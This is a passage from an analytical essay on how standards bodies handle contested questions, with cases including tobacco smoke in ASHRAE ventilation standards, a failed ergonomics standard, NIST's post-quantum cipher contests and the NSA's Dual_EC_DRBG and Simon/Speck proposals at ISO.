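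A new committee produced a draft in 1996 that assumed no smoking. Philip Morris gave employees and potential allies a 239-page briefing book on how to object, and ASHRAE received nearly 9,000 comments, though not all came from the industry and its allies. The committee was still working through them in 1997 when ASHRAE's board voted 24 to 0 to revise the existing standard piece by piece, which meant withdrawing the draft. A Philip Morris employee who had lobbied the board called this "a major victory". But ASHRAE removed the allowance for moderate smoking in 1999, and ANSI rejected the company's appeals.

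ASHRAE's president denied in 2002 that the tobacco industry had undue influence. According to ACHR News' *Proposed 62.1P Standard Avoids ETS, Odors, and Health in Nonsmoking Spaces* (2002), Richard Hayter of ASHRAE's policy committee called the standard "an engineering design document" and said the health effects of tobacco smoke were outside its purpose. Two years earlier, another ASHRAE committee had said that the society's standards should consider health. ASHRAE has since moved much closer to its critics' position. In a position document on tobacco smoke, ASHRAE (2020) recommended banning smoking inside and near buildings.

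The memos are good evidence of what Philip Morris wanted and did, but weaker evidence that the company caused each decision, since its staff had reason to claim credit. In addition, no health organisation took part in writing the 1989 edition, and the American Medical Association joined the committee only in 2001. Open meetings do not produce a balanced debate if only one side can pay people to attend.

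### Thirteen years without an ergonomics standard

In 1990, a committee called Z365 began work on a voluntary American standard for preventing musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints. The standard covered only the neck and upper limbs, where repetitive work can lead to conditions such as carpal tunnel syndrome. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, ran the committee under ANSI's rules. The committee's 55 members included people from industry, unions, insurers and health professions.

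The committee published a first draft in about 1998. ISHN's *ANSI takes a crack at it* (2001) announced the second that February. Under the new draft, according to Relias Media's *Can ANSI succeed where OSHA failed?*, employers should survey jobs for signs of risk and analyse the ones that needed it. Its only guidance on when a survey should lead to an analysis was that each organisation "may want to establish criteria". An employer could follow that advice with almost any criteria, much as a grain elevator operator could with the rule on removing dust. A union safety director still thought the draft would be a useful blueprint for employers who wanted to do the right thing, but said the others needed a binding OSHA rule.

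Food retailers thought the draft demanded far too much. The Food Marketing Institute (2001), their trade association, wrote that scientists had not agreed on how much exposure caused which disorder, or on whether the proposed measures would prevent injuries. It also called the standard's voluntary status "illusory", because courts and regulators would use the standard to judge employers. Congress had repealed OSHA's ergonomics rule the same week, and the retailers saw the draft as a way to bring the rule back.

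The Institute argued that only employers were directly affected, and complained that consultants, academics, regulators and employee representatives dominated the committee. That definition would exclude injured workers, such as a cashier with a wrist injury, from those directly affected by a standard on wrist injuries. The committee later adopted a final draft, and 19 organisations appealed. EHS Today's *Industry Groups Appeal Draft Ergo Standard* reported that their complaints included a "pro-standard" committee and barriers to public participation.

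An ANSI panel upheld the industry appeal in October 2003 and placed new obligations on the National Safety Council, which had already spent $531,000 on the project. The Council resigned on 29 October. In EHS Today's *NSC Abandons Voluntary Ergonomics Standard* (2003), an ANSI official said that another organisation could apply to take over, but "absent that we have no standard". No organisation had come forward by mid-November.

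The two sides disagree about whether this was obstruction. In EHS Today's *Is the NSC Stepping Back from Workplace Safety?* (2003), the Council's president called the industry's legal efforts unprecedented. *Ergo Barbarians Pillage ANSI Ergonomics Standard* (2003), a strongly pro-union blog post, quotes a union official's charge that ANSI had "basically caved". But the industry groups won their appeal before a panel outside the committee, so their complaints about procedure were not obviously a pretext. The Council's board had also told its managers in February 2002 to find a way to give up the role, so the appeal may have ended a project that its sponsor no longer wanted to fund.

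Employers do not always win such appeals. ISHN's *ANSI rejects appeal to withdraw construction industry MSD standard* reports that five construction trade associations failed to overturn a 2007 standard on the same type of injury.

### Why the remedies conflict

An outsider can usually spot vague wording or notice that a promised standard never appeared. False agreement is harder to detect because the finished text looks the same whether or not the members were sure. Castleman and Ziem wanted open minutes, disclosure of financial interests and a public archive for unpublished data. These reforms would help readers find hidden disputes, but they would also give opponents more material for appeals.

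Appeals pose a similar problem because either side can use them. Daynard appealed to challenge a standard that ignored the health evidence, and Philip Morris appealed to defend smoking in buildings. Making appeals harder would have helped the Z365 committee finish its work, but it would also have made the 1989 ventilation standard harder to challenge. Money also affects who can appeal. The American Lung Association paid Daynard's expenses for some meetings, while Philip Morris had lawyers and consultants who could follow the committee for years.

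Critics make similar complaints about who sits on the committees for radio-frequency limits and about company influence on European AI standards. It is unclear how common these failures are, because critics tend to study standards that went wrong and Cheit chose private bodies with good reputations.

Castleman and Ziem argued that better scientists would not solve the whole problem, because choosing an acceptable exposure is partly a political decision. They thought the people exposed should have a substantial say in it. They pointed to Norway, where the authorities treated documenting the evidence on a chemical as ideally a scientific task and setting the limit as a political one. The authorities openly acknowledged that their limits reflected economic as well as medical considerations.

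## The case for leaving the disputed question to another body

A third view is that consensus committees should write only what their members can settle among themselves, such as how to sample the air in a workshop or how to format an encrypted message, and leave another body to decide how much vapour is harmful, how much harm is acceptable, or which cipher is secure. Norway's practice of separating the evidence on a chemical from the choice of a limit is close to this view.

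People who hold this view disagree about which other body should decide. ISO's acoustics committee leaves each country to decide how much noise is acceptable. ACGIH and similar bodies want independent experts to assess the evidence without negotiating with industry or unions. Many cryptographers prefer a public contest in which anyone can try to break a design before it becomes a standard.

### Ciphers outside ISO's scope

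For more than a decade, ISO kept encryption algorithms, or ciphers, out of its standards. The US government had adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and ISO began work on an almost identical international text in 1980. According to *Standards for Data Security* (Price, 1988), the responsible committee met in Washington in May 1986 and asked ISO's governing body, the Council, whether publication was wise. The Council abandoned the project when publication was imminent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a slightly different account, in which ISO voted to approve the cipher that year. If that is right, the Council probably stopped a text that members had already accepted.

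When ISO and IEC set up a new security committee around 1990, they excluded encryption algorithms from its scope for political reasons. Mitchell, drawing on nearly 30 years of standards work, wrote in *Challenges in standardising cryptography* that some governments still wanted to control encryption, and that the DES project had failed under US government pressure. The committee could still standardise related techniques, such as ways of applying a cipher to a long message and checksums that reveal tampering.

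ISO offered a register of cryptographic algorithms instead of a standard. CSA Group's *Data Cryptographic Techniques* (1994), the Canadian edition of the register's rules, describes it as a common reference point that gave each algorithm a unique name. Any National Body could enter an algorithm and keep its workings secret. Schneier (1996) noted in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that registration implied nothing about quality, although "ISO/IEC 9979 Registered" sounded like an endorsement. Only three algorithms were registered at the time. In *Simon, Speck and ISO* (2014), the security researcher Peter Gutmann more bluntly called the register a compromise by which ISO "appeared to do something but didn't really do anything".

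ISO reversed the policy in the early 2000s. Mitchell does not explain why, but the United States had relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000, which probably removed much of the pressure. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Encryption algorithms* (2005) specified six ciphers, including triple DES, which applies the once-abandoned DES cipher three times. ISO withdrew the register's rules that September, according to *ISO/IEC 9979*, an entry in an online directory of technical identifiers.

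Excluding DES kept ISO out of a political fight, but it did not pass the technical question to anyone better able to answer it, and banks around the world used DES anyway. Exclusion can also fail when the committee has good technical reasons for it. In the early 1990s, ISO's experts judged that MD5, a function for making short fingerprints of files, was unsuitable for standardisation. The IETF published it in one of its documents, and developers adopted it widely. The Flame malware later exploited its weaknesses. Developers could not have told from MD5's absence from ISO's catalogue that the experts had rejected it.

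### Hearing loss without a noise limit

The acoustics committee divided its subject more carefully. ISO's *Acoustics — Estimation of noise-induced hearing loss* (2013), usually known as ISO 1999, gives a method for predicting how much hearing a population will lose after a given number of years at a given noise level. The user starts with H, the hearing level that people of a certain age would have without the noise, and N, the shift that the noise causes. Both are in decibels, and higher values mean worse hearing. The combined level is:

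H′ = H + N − (H × N)/120

Suppose age alone would put the median worker at 20 decibels and noise adds 15. The result is 20 + 15 − 2.5, or 32.5 decibels. Whether this worker has a disability depends on where a country sets the threshold, which the standard calls a "fence". The worker is over a fence of 25 decibels but under one of 35.

ISO lets the user choose the fence, the hearing threshold level above which a person counts as impaired, and lets each country set the permissible exposure. The standard's introduction explains that these choices depend on "ethical, social, economic, and political factors not amenable to international standardization". The language people speak may also matter, because the frequencies needed to understand speech can differ between languages. The first edition included a specific formula for the risk of impairment, but the committee later dropped it. The 2013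 edition warns that it is not a complete guide to protection and that countries need to add their own rules.

Unlike a single limit, this arrangement lets a country that wants stricter protection choose a lower exposure without disputing the hearing data, and lets a country that doubts the data say so without seeming to care less about workers. However, some countries may lack the staff or money to set their own limit. Many governments adopted ACGIH's list of chemical limits, so a value judgement left to governments may in practice be made by whichever private body publishes a convenient number.

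The factual part of ISO 1999 was also less secure than it looked. In *Acoustics — Estimation of noise-induced hearing loss* (2025), a draft of the next edition, the committee reported that nobody could now trace how its predecessors had derived their estimates of N. Anyone who had used the 1990 or 2013 edition to set a noise limit or settle a compensation claim had relied on those estimates. The working group could not assess whether the derivation was valid. It calculated new values from the same two underlying models, compared them with a broader set of published data, and proposed to issue the new edition as a Technical Specification. ISO sent the draft back to the committee in July 2025.

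### Expert commissions

A standards body can also give the disputed question to a standing commission of scientists, who sit as individuals and do not represent a country, an employer or a union. In the solvent example, a commission of toxicologists would review the studies and report the concentration at which nerve damage begins. A standards committee would write the method for measuring the vapour, and a government would choose the limit after considering what protection costs. Some commissions also publish limits themselves, as ICNIRP does for radio-frequency exposure.

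The main argument for a commission is that bargaining is a poor way to establish a fact. If manufacturers accept a limit of ten parts per million in return for five more years to install fans, the limit reflects a deal and is little evidence of what exposure damages nerves. ACGIH defends its limits on these grounds. A commission can also put its reasoning in one place. If new evidence appears, it can review the question once, and the committees that write standards for fans, gas monitors and respirators can all cite the result.

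Critics reply that choosing a commission's members can replace open argument. In a consensus process, a manufacturer or a union can object and insist on an answer, and its country can appeal. The people who appoint a commission can avoid the argument by leaving out anyone who would object. A panel can also become unbalanced without any bad intent. Suppose that 60 of 100 qualified toxicologists think ten parts per million is harmful and 40 do not. Researchers who suspect harm are more likely to study it, so a panel of ten who have published on nerve damage might include nine who think that level is harmful. Their report would look almost unanimous, although the field is split. If members choose their own successors, the imbalance can last for decades.

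Rules on conflicts of interest deal with only part of this problem. They can keep a manufacturer's staff off the panel, but where industry pays for most of the research, they may also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. ACGIH took the opposite risk when it let specialists from Dow and DuPont review their employers' products. Experts can also compromise among themselves with no industry members present, as the National Academy of Sciences panel on grain dust did when it settled on a sixty-fourth of an inch.

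A commission can reduce these problems by publishing its selection criteria, inviting comments on drafts and printing dissenting opinions. These measures restore much of the open debate without giving interested parties a vote on the facts. They help most when the commission keeps its estimate of harm separate from its judgment of what harm is acceptable.

### Contests that invite attacks

NIST has made public competitions the best-known way to choose a cipher. It publishes the requirements, accepts designs from anyone, and asks researchers to find flaws before it writes a standard. To find a successor to DES, it accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and later narrowed them to five. Public analysis of the finalists ended on 15 May 2000. That October, NIST chose Rijndael, a design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) after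 further public comment.

Contests give people a reason to publish flaws. A company that sells a solvent gains little by publicising evidence that the solvent is harmful, whereas a team in a cipher contest benefits when a rival's design fails. Outsiders can also build a reputation by breaking a prominent candidate.

In 2016, NIST opened a contest for methods that would survive attacks by quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption then in use. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts 69 complete submissions, 20 of which researchers broke during the first round. The rules required that breaking any design take at least as much computing as searching for a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimated at 2¹⁴³ basic operations on an ordinary computer. A design failed if anyone found an attack that needed less. NIST finished this phase in 2025,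 so attackers had far longer than the 36 months that ISO normally allows a project to reach its final vote.

One of the later failures was SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It used a technique from 2011, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had posted an attack. The technique required each side to publish extra information about certain points on an elliptic curve, and *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) shows how to use that information to recover the secret.

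The attack was very cheap to run. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post to NIST's public forum, quotes the preprint's figure of about 62 minutes on a single processor core for the smallest proposed version. The published paper cut this to about ten minutes. Larger versions offered little protection. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for them. None of these sources gives a price for the attack, but renting one core for an hour costs a few cents.

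HAWK, a digital signature scheme for checking who sent a message, failed less completely. It entered another contest that NIST announced in 2022. Liu (2025) again encouraged researchers on NIST's behalf to attack the candidates in a December 2025 post, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) list HAWK among the nine designs that reached the third round in May 2026. A reply in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's warning about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

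HAWK's security depended on hiding the structure of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the secret much easier to recover, but they had not found one that an attacker could use. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, which cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

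The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The versions meant for real use were still impractical to break, but the estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, far below the 2¹⁴³ minimum.

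The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Doubling the parameters would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Another researcher reached similar results without the AI model later that week. NIST had not standardised HAWK or SIKE, so it could drop them without withdrawing a standard.

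### When a contest has tested enough

A design can survive a contest and still be insecure. SIKE's underlying technique had lasted 11 years, and HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. Bernstein calls the known failure rates among the 2017 submissions "strikingly high" and warns that the true rates could be much higher. Any process that rejects designs already known to be broken will look perfect on the day of the decision, because later attacks have not happened yet.

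Someone therefore has to decide when to stop waiting. In the AES contest, NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough and knew of no attacks on them, so it picked the one that seemed best overall, considering speed and flexibility as well. NIST (2016) lists openness and balance among the principles of its development process, but NIST keeps the final decision about what goes into a standard. Its director also asked an advisory committee to review that process, and the committee convened a panel of outside experts, which again raises the question of who picks the experts.

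The common minimum does not always give a clear answer either. The designers of Kyber, a method now used in internet encryption, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, but said the figure could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction. The low end, 2¹³⁵, is below the minimum. NIST, which later standardised Kyber as ML-KEM, had to judge whether an uncertain estimate was good enough, much as a committee does with a vapour limit.

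Contests work best when anyone can check a failure. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify because others can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened form of AES at the same time. Nobody could run that attack in full because it still needed an impractical amount of data and computing. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking the method before they were confident in it.

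Most health disputes are harder still. A study that finds nerve damage at eight parts per million does not end an argument the way a working attack does. Other toxicologists may reply that the workers had also breathed a second chemical or that the exposure records were poor, and nobody can quickly repeat 20 years of exposure. If a study finds no damage, critics can say that it was too small or too short. A contest could compare instruments for measuring the vapour, because a laboratory can prepare air with a known concentration. A contest over the limit itself would require the two sides to agree first on what evidence would show that ten parts per million was unsafe, which is a large part of their dispute.

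## Whether a technical objection can stop a standard: two NSA designs at ISO

Contests give outsiders a reason to try to break a cipher, but most standards committees do not run them. In an ordinary ISO committee, an expert who doubts a design has to persuade colleagues and then countries. Two proposals from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for security techniques, had opposite outcomes. The NSA protects American government communications and also breaks into other people's, so its designs attract both interest and suspicion. In 2005 SC 27 adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that could hide a back door. In April 2018 its cryptography experts voted to drop Simon and Speck, two ciphers that nobody had broken.

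### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Encryption keys are made from random numbers because anyone who can guess a key can read the message. A computer collects a little true randomness from physical events and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom generator. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and changes it after each block of output. Some of the output becomes public in normal use. For example, when a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses others from the same generator to make keys. If an eavesdropper could work out the state from the public numbers, they could calculate the keys.

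Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point P by 7 means adding seven copies of P. A computer can quickly multiply P by a 256-bit number s, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

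The standard supplies two points, P and Q. John Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a 2013 presentation by one of NIST's cryptographers, reduced the algorithm to two steps. Starting from a secret state s, the generator repeats them for as long as it needs more output:

1. It multiplies Q by s, takes the x-coordinate of the result, and outputs most of its bits.
2. It multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the new s.

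In the smallest version, the x-coordinate has 256 bits. The generator discards 16 of them and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes.

The algorithm is safe only if nobody knows the number d for which P = dQ. Such a number always exists on these curves. Finding it from two random points is infeasible, but a designer who picks d first and uses it to calculate one point from the other already knows it.

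Suppose that d is 5 and the current state is 7. The output gives away nearly all of the x-coordinate of 7Q. An attacker who fills in the missing bits has the point 7Q, without knowing that the multiplier was 7. But the attacker can multiply this point by 5, and five times 7Q is the same as seven times 5Q, which is 7P. The x-coordinate of 7P is the generator's next state, and from there the attacker can calculate everything the generator will produce. For any state s:

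d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The 16 missing bits add little work for the attacker. They have 65,536 possible values, about half of which correspond to points on the curve, and the attacker can check which one correctly predicts the next output. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson tried the attack with a Q they had made themselves. They reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* (2007) that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment.

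### An American comment rewrites the draft

By the summer of 2003, SC 27 was well into drafting a standard for random-number generation that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. *Dual EC*, a history of the algorithm by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), reports from the committee's papers that most of the comments were minor corrections, but that the United States objected to the whole document. It said that the draft lacked depth and attached a 153-page replacement, based on unfinished work by an ANSI committee on banking standards. The replacement contained a full description of Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same P and Q that NIST later used.

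ISO published the standard in 2005 with Dual_EC_DRBG in it. One country's objection had therefore changed a draft that most of the others had already approved. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, a Reuters report by Joseph Menn (2017), described leaked NSA documents in which the agency counted the algorithm's inclusion as a success and told how it had guided the proposal through four ISO meetings. Packaging the algorithm with others probably helped, because a delegation that disliked it would have had to pick it out from a long text, much of which the delegation may have wanted.

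*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) argues that starting at ANSI and ISO kept the design away from academic cryptographers. Few universities belonged to ANSI because its fees were high, and only national standards bodies can join ISO. NIST's proposals normally get much more academic scrutiny, but NIST began its own document slightly later and relied on the work at ANSI and ISO.

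### What the objectors knew

Kelsey, who was helping to write NIST's version, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that July, replied that Q was essentially the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who had kept that private key could calculate d. Johnson added that NSA had rejected generating Q by a standard method, which would have made it much harder for the designers to know d, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

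By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack. They applied for patents on using the back door and on avoiding it, but apparently did not tell the ANSI committee. Ferguson told the committee about the problem later that year. Kelsey said the problem "didn't seem like a real threat". NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way.

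In 2006, academics found a different flaw, a bias that made some outputs slightly more likely than others. Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway showed this first, followed by Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007), thought the bias too small to make the algorithm unusable but still a cause for concern. The obvious remedy was to output far fewer bits at each step. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this would also have closed the back door, because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST received Gjøsteen's paper after the deadline for comments. It acted on at least two other late comments, but published the algorithm in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

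Shumow and Ferguson made the possible back door public in a short conference talk in August 2007. They did not accuse NIST of planting it and said they could not tell whether the designer knew the secret number, d. In a letter replying to Schneier's article, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the number, and it kept the algorithm.

Kostyuk and Landau think NIST should have asked whether someone could have corrupted the algorithm. Instead, it looked for evidence that someone had, which would have had to come from inside a secret agency. Ferguson had already used algebra to show that corruption was possible.

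### An alternative that nobody used

Users could have removed the danger by generating their own points. NIST added an appendix to its document explaining how to do this in a way that others could verify, but as far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever did.

One reason is that NIST's document also recommended against new points, "to avoid using potentially weak points", and required the supplied ones in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's test for cryptographic equipment. A company that wanted to sell to federal agencies therefore could not choose safe points and still get the certificate. NIST had written the certification rule into a draft before it added the option of other points, and never changed the rule to match.

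NSA had asked for certification to cover existing devices that used its points, and at least one vendor had already built them in. Kelsey later said the obvious choice was to generate new points verifiably and make those the default. NIST could have done so and still allowed NSA's points as an option for older devices. Instead, it left people who doubted NSA's points to deal with the problem themselves.

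Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had also paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred generator in BSAFE, a toolkit for software developers. Richard George, a former technical director at NSA, gave a more innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He said the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to pick their own parameters. Bernstein and colleagues replied that NSA had not publicly explained the payment to RSA or the certification rule.

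### After the 2013 disclosures

According to documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the agency had sought funding to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. The Guardian, ProPublica and The New York Times published the story on 5 September 2013. Five days later, NIST announced that it would reopen the document for comment, and that month it told users to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 2014, it removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It made the removal final in 2015. ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

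The key mathematics had been public since 2007. The leaks gave people reason to believe that NSA had kept the number d, though there is still no public proof that it did. In 2014, Bernstein and colleagues helped to show that anyone who had d could use it in practice. They replaced the points in several software libraries with their own and attacked secure web connections. A cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's state in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE and in about an hour for another.

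Other attackers could use the design too. The network equipment maker Juniper had built Dual_EC_DRBG into its operating system, apparently at the request of the US Defense Department. Bloomberg reported that in 2012 a group linked to the Chinese government changed the parameters, which gave the group its own back door.

In a later talk, Kelsey (2015) listed four causes of NIST's failure. NIST had depended on NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, the small editing committee had ignored or played down outside comments, a committee member had championed the algorithm, and the records were poor. NIST employed four cryptographers at the time of the approval and more than three times as many by 2019. It also began to accept proposals only in writing and to name NSA publicly whenever the agency helped design a standard. These reforms did not bind ISO, which received another NSA proposal in 2014.

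### Simon and Speck

Simon and Speck are block ciphers, which encrypt a fixed-size block of data by repeating a simple scrambling step called a round. NSA published them in 2013, shortly before the Snowden reports. It designed them for very small devices, with Simon suited to hardware and Speck to software. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* explained that an ISO standard would help the Defense Department buy secure equipment from commercial suppliers. The United States proposed adding both ciphers to an existing standard on lightweight encryption.

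*An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* (2019), by Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, covers the eight meetings that followed. Both took part as experts and opposed the proposal, so their judgements of NSA's conduct need some caution. Their ballot counts are easier to trust, and Menn's independent reporting matches them on how close the first two ballots were.

The working group opened a study period at Mexico City in October 2014. Only four countries had replied by the next meeting, at Kuching in Malaysia in April 2015. Russia and the United States were in favour, and Norway and Germany were against. The group extended the study by six months but let the proposers circulate a preliminary draft. In its new request for comments, the group no longer asked whether the ciphers should be in the standard.

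At Jaipur in October 2015, about half of the experts who had commented said they did not yet understand the ciphers' security well enough, and most of those wanted to see the designers' reasoning. Louis Wingers, one of the designers, said that providing it was not their job. The NSA officials also questioned their critics' expertise, according to witnesses who spoke to Menn. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, then wrote to dozens of cryptographers for support and asked how companies could trust ISO algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard only a few years earlier.

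At Tampa in April 2016, the experts preferred writing a second working draft to moving to a ballot of countries, by 16 to 8 with 8 abstentions. By October, at Abu Dhabi, the editors had agreed to remove the versions with 48-bit blocks. They declared that the experts had reached consensus, and the draft went to a ballot.

At this stage, a two-thirds majority could be enough if the committee's leaders doubted that there was consensus. The countries voted three times:

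| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | Two-thirds reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | No |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | Yes |
| December 2017 to February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | No |

A single country changing sides would have reversed any of these results. After the first ballot, the group met in Hamilton, New Zealand. The editors dropped every version with a block smaller than 128 bits and produced a paper on the design, which was enough for the second ballot to pass narrowly.

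The proposal now had enough votes to move on. But at the Berlin meeting in October 2017, the experts were still unhappy with the paper, and the editors would not answer further questions about it. The group concluded that sustained opposition remained and called a third ballot. An objection had also delayed a draft with enough votes in 2003.

The third ballot failed. At the next meeting, in Wuhan in April 2018, the editors joined by Skype and asked for a fourth ballot. Of the 16 countries present, 8 voted to cancel the project, 4 voted for another ballot and 4 abstained. SC 27 later ratified the cancellation.

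### The missing design reasons

Cryptographers usually publish a design rationale with a new cipher, listing the attacks they tried and explaining choices such as the number of rounds. Outsiders can then skip the attacks that failed and tell whether a new attack does more damage than the designers expected. NSA published no such analysis in 2013, and the paper it eventually gave ISO relied largely on other people's published work.

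The sharpest dispute was over the security margin. Researchers test a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. If the best attack gets through 50 of 68 rounds, the margin is the remaining 18, or 26%. In its paper, NSA put the margins at around 30% on average and above 25% for every version. The critics tried to check this using the paper's own figures.

Their method can be applied to the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys, which has 68 rounds. The designers reported that the best single statistical pattern covered 37 rounds. They wrote that, as a very conservative estimate, several patterns acting together might extend this by 50%, to 55.5 rounds. An attacker can usually add a round at each end, for a total of 57.5. That leaves 10.5 of the 68 rounds, or about 15%, well below NSA's figure. For Speck, the critics' highest estimate for any version was 18%.

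NSA's designers answered that readers had mistaken a cautious upper bound for a measurement, and lowered the figure from 50% to 25%. That change raises the margin in the example to 29%, so this one estimate accounted for nearly all of the disagreement about Simon. The designers said that published research and their own internal analysis supported the 25% figure, but they did not release the internal analysis. They also said that Simon would remain secure even if the true figure were higher. Neither calculation produces an attack on the full cipher. The critics objected that they could not tell how much future attacks could improve.

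At Berlin, delegates also asked whether NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. After the cancellation, NSA said it knew of no technique that would let anyone, itself included, exploit either cipher. It cited more than 70 papers by outside researchers to support its view that the ciphers were secure, and said it had certified the versions with the longest keys for national security systems.

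This is a serious argument. Chris Mitchell, the British delegate whose history of ISO's earlier ban on ciphers appears above, supported the proposal and told Menn that nobody had broken the algorithms. A back door like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG would also be much harder to hide in such a simple cipher. Ashur and Luykx note that a trapdoor only the designer could use would be a form of public-key encryption, which nobody knows how to build from a few basic operations of this kind. The more realistic worry was that NSA knew an attack that academics had not yet discovered.

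Opponents could also question whether ISO needed the ciphers. It had already standardised two other lightweight designs, PRESENT and CLEFIA, and AES was good enough for most uses. Curtis Dukes, the former head of NSA's defensive division, himself told Menn that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about the need. Even if both ciphers were sound, rejecting them would therefore have done ISO's users fairly little harm, whereas a committee that rejects a vapour limit may leave workers with no limit at all.

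When it explained the cancellation, the working group said that the experts did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and that the decision was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms".

### Proposers as editors

The draft's two editors, Doug Shors and Louis Wingers, were NSA employees who had helped to design the ciphers. Proposers often edit ISO drafts because they know the subject and are willing to do the work. But the editor also collects objections, writes the replies and suggests when the draft is ready to move on. When experts raised doubts about security before the Tampa meeting, the editors replied that the group had already decided to include Simon and Speck. They based this on the report of the Kuching meeting, which recorded no answer to that question.

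Something similar may have happened with Dual_EC_DRBG. *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article, cites a New York Times report that NSA had worked to become the sole editor of the standard. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since few people outside the drafting group were objecting. With Simon and Speck, the editors could keep the project going for more than three years, but they could not make countries vote for it. Being the editors may even have hurt them, because an independent editor might have pressed the designers for better answers, or recorded that they had none to give. Delegates who got no answer from these editors could only register their complaint by voting.

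### How abstentions affected the result

In the first ballot, 15 of the 49 countries that responded voted in favour, 8 voted against and 26 abstained, so fewer than a third supported the proposal. Because so many countries abstained, 8 votes against were enough to keep it below two-thirds. If all 49 had voted for or against, opponents would have needed 17 votes.

Abstaining made sense for most of them, because few national bodies have anyone who can judge a new cipher. The usual participants come from about ten countries. But some bodies without experts approve proposals by default. Ashur and Luykx complain that opponents had to approach countries one by one to prevent this, which put the burden of proof on the people with doubts. Missing expertise could therefore help either side, since an abstention made each opposing vote count for more and an automatic approval offset part of the informed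 opposition.

NSA stressed that a solid majority had supported the ciphers in each ballot, but said the proposal had fallen short of an "effective 75%" requirement. The actual requirement at this stage was two-thirds. NSA may have been thinking of the later enquiry vote, which limits negative votes to 25%. Even the most favourable of the three ballots had 32% against, so the draft would have failed the enquiry vote unless some countries changed their positions or more supporters took part.

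### Why the outcomes differed

The definition of consensus is an unlikely explanation. It was already broad enough to let a chair take a serious objection into account, and SC 27 worked by consensus in both periods. But voting practice did become clearer. According to Ashur and Luykx, the group was at first unsure when experts or countries should vote, and settled this only during the dispute. At Jaipur, for example, the head of the American delegation asked for a vote of countries during the meeting. The rules did not provide for this, and the group had to ratify the result later by the proper procedure.

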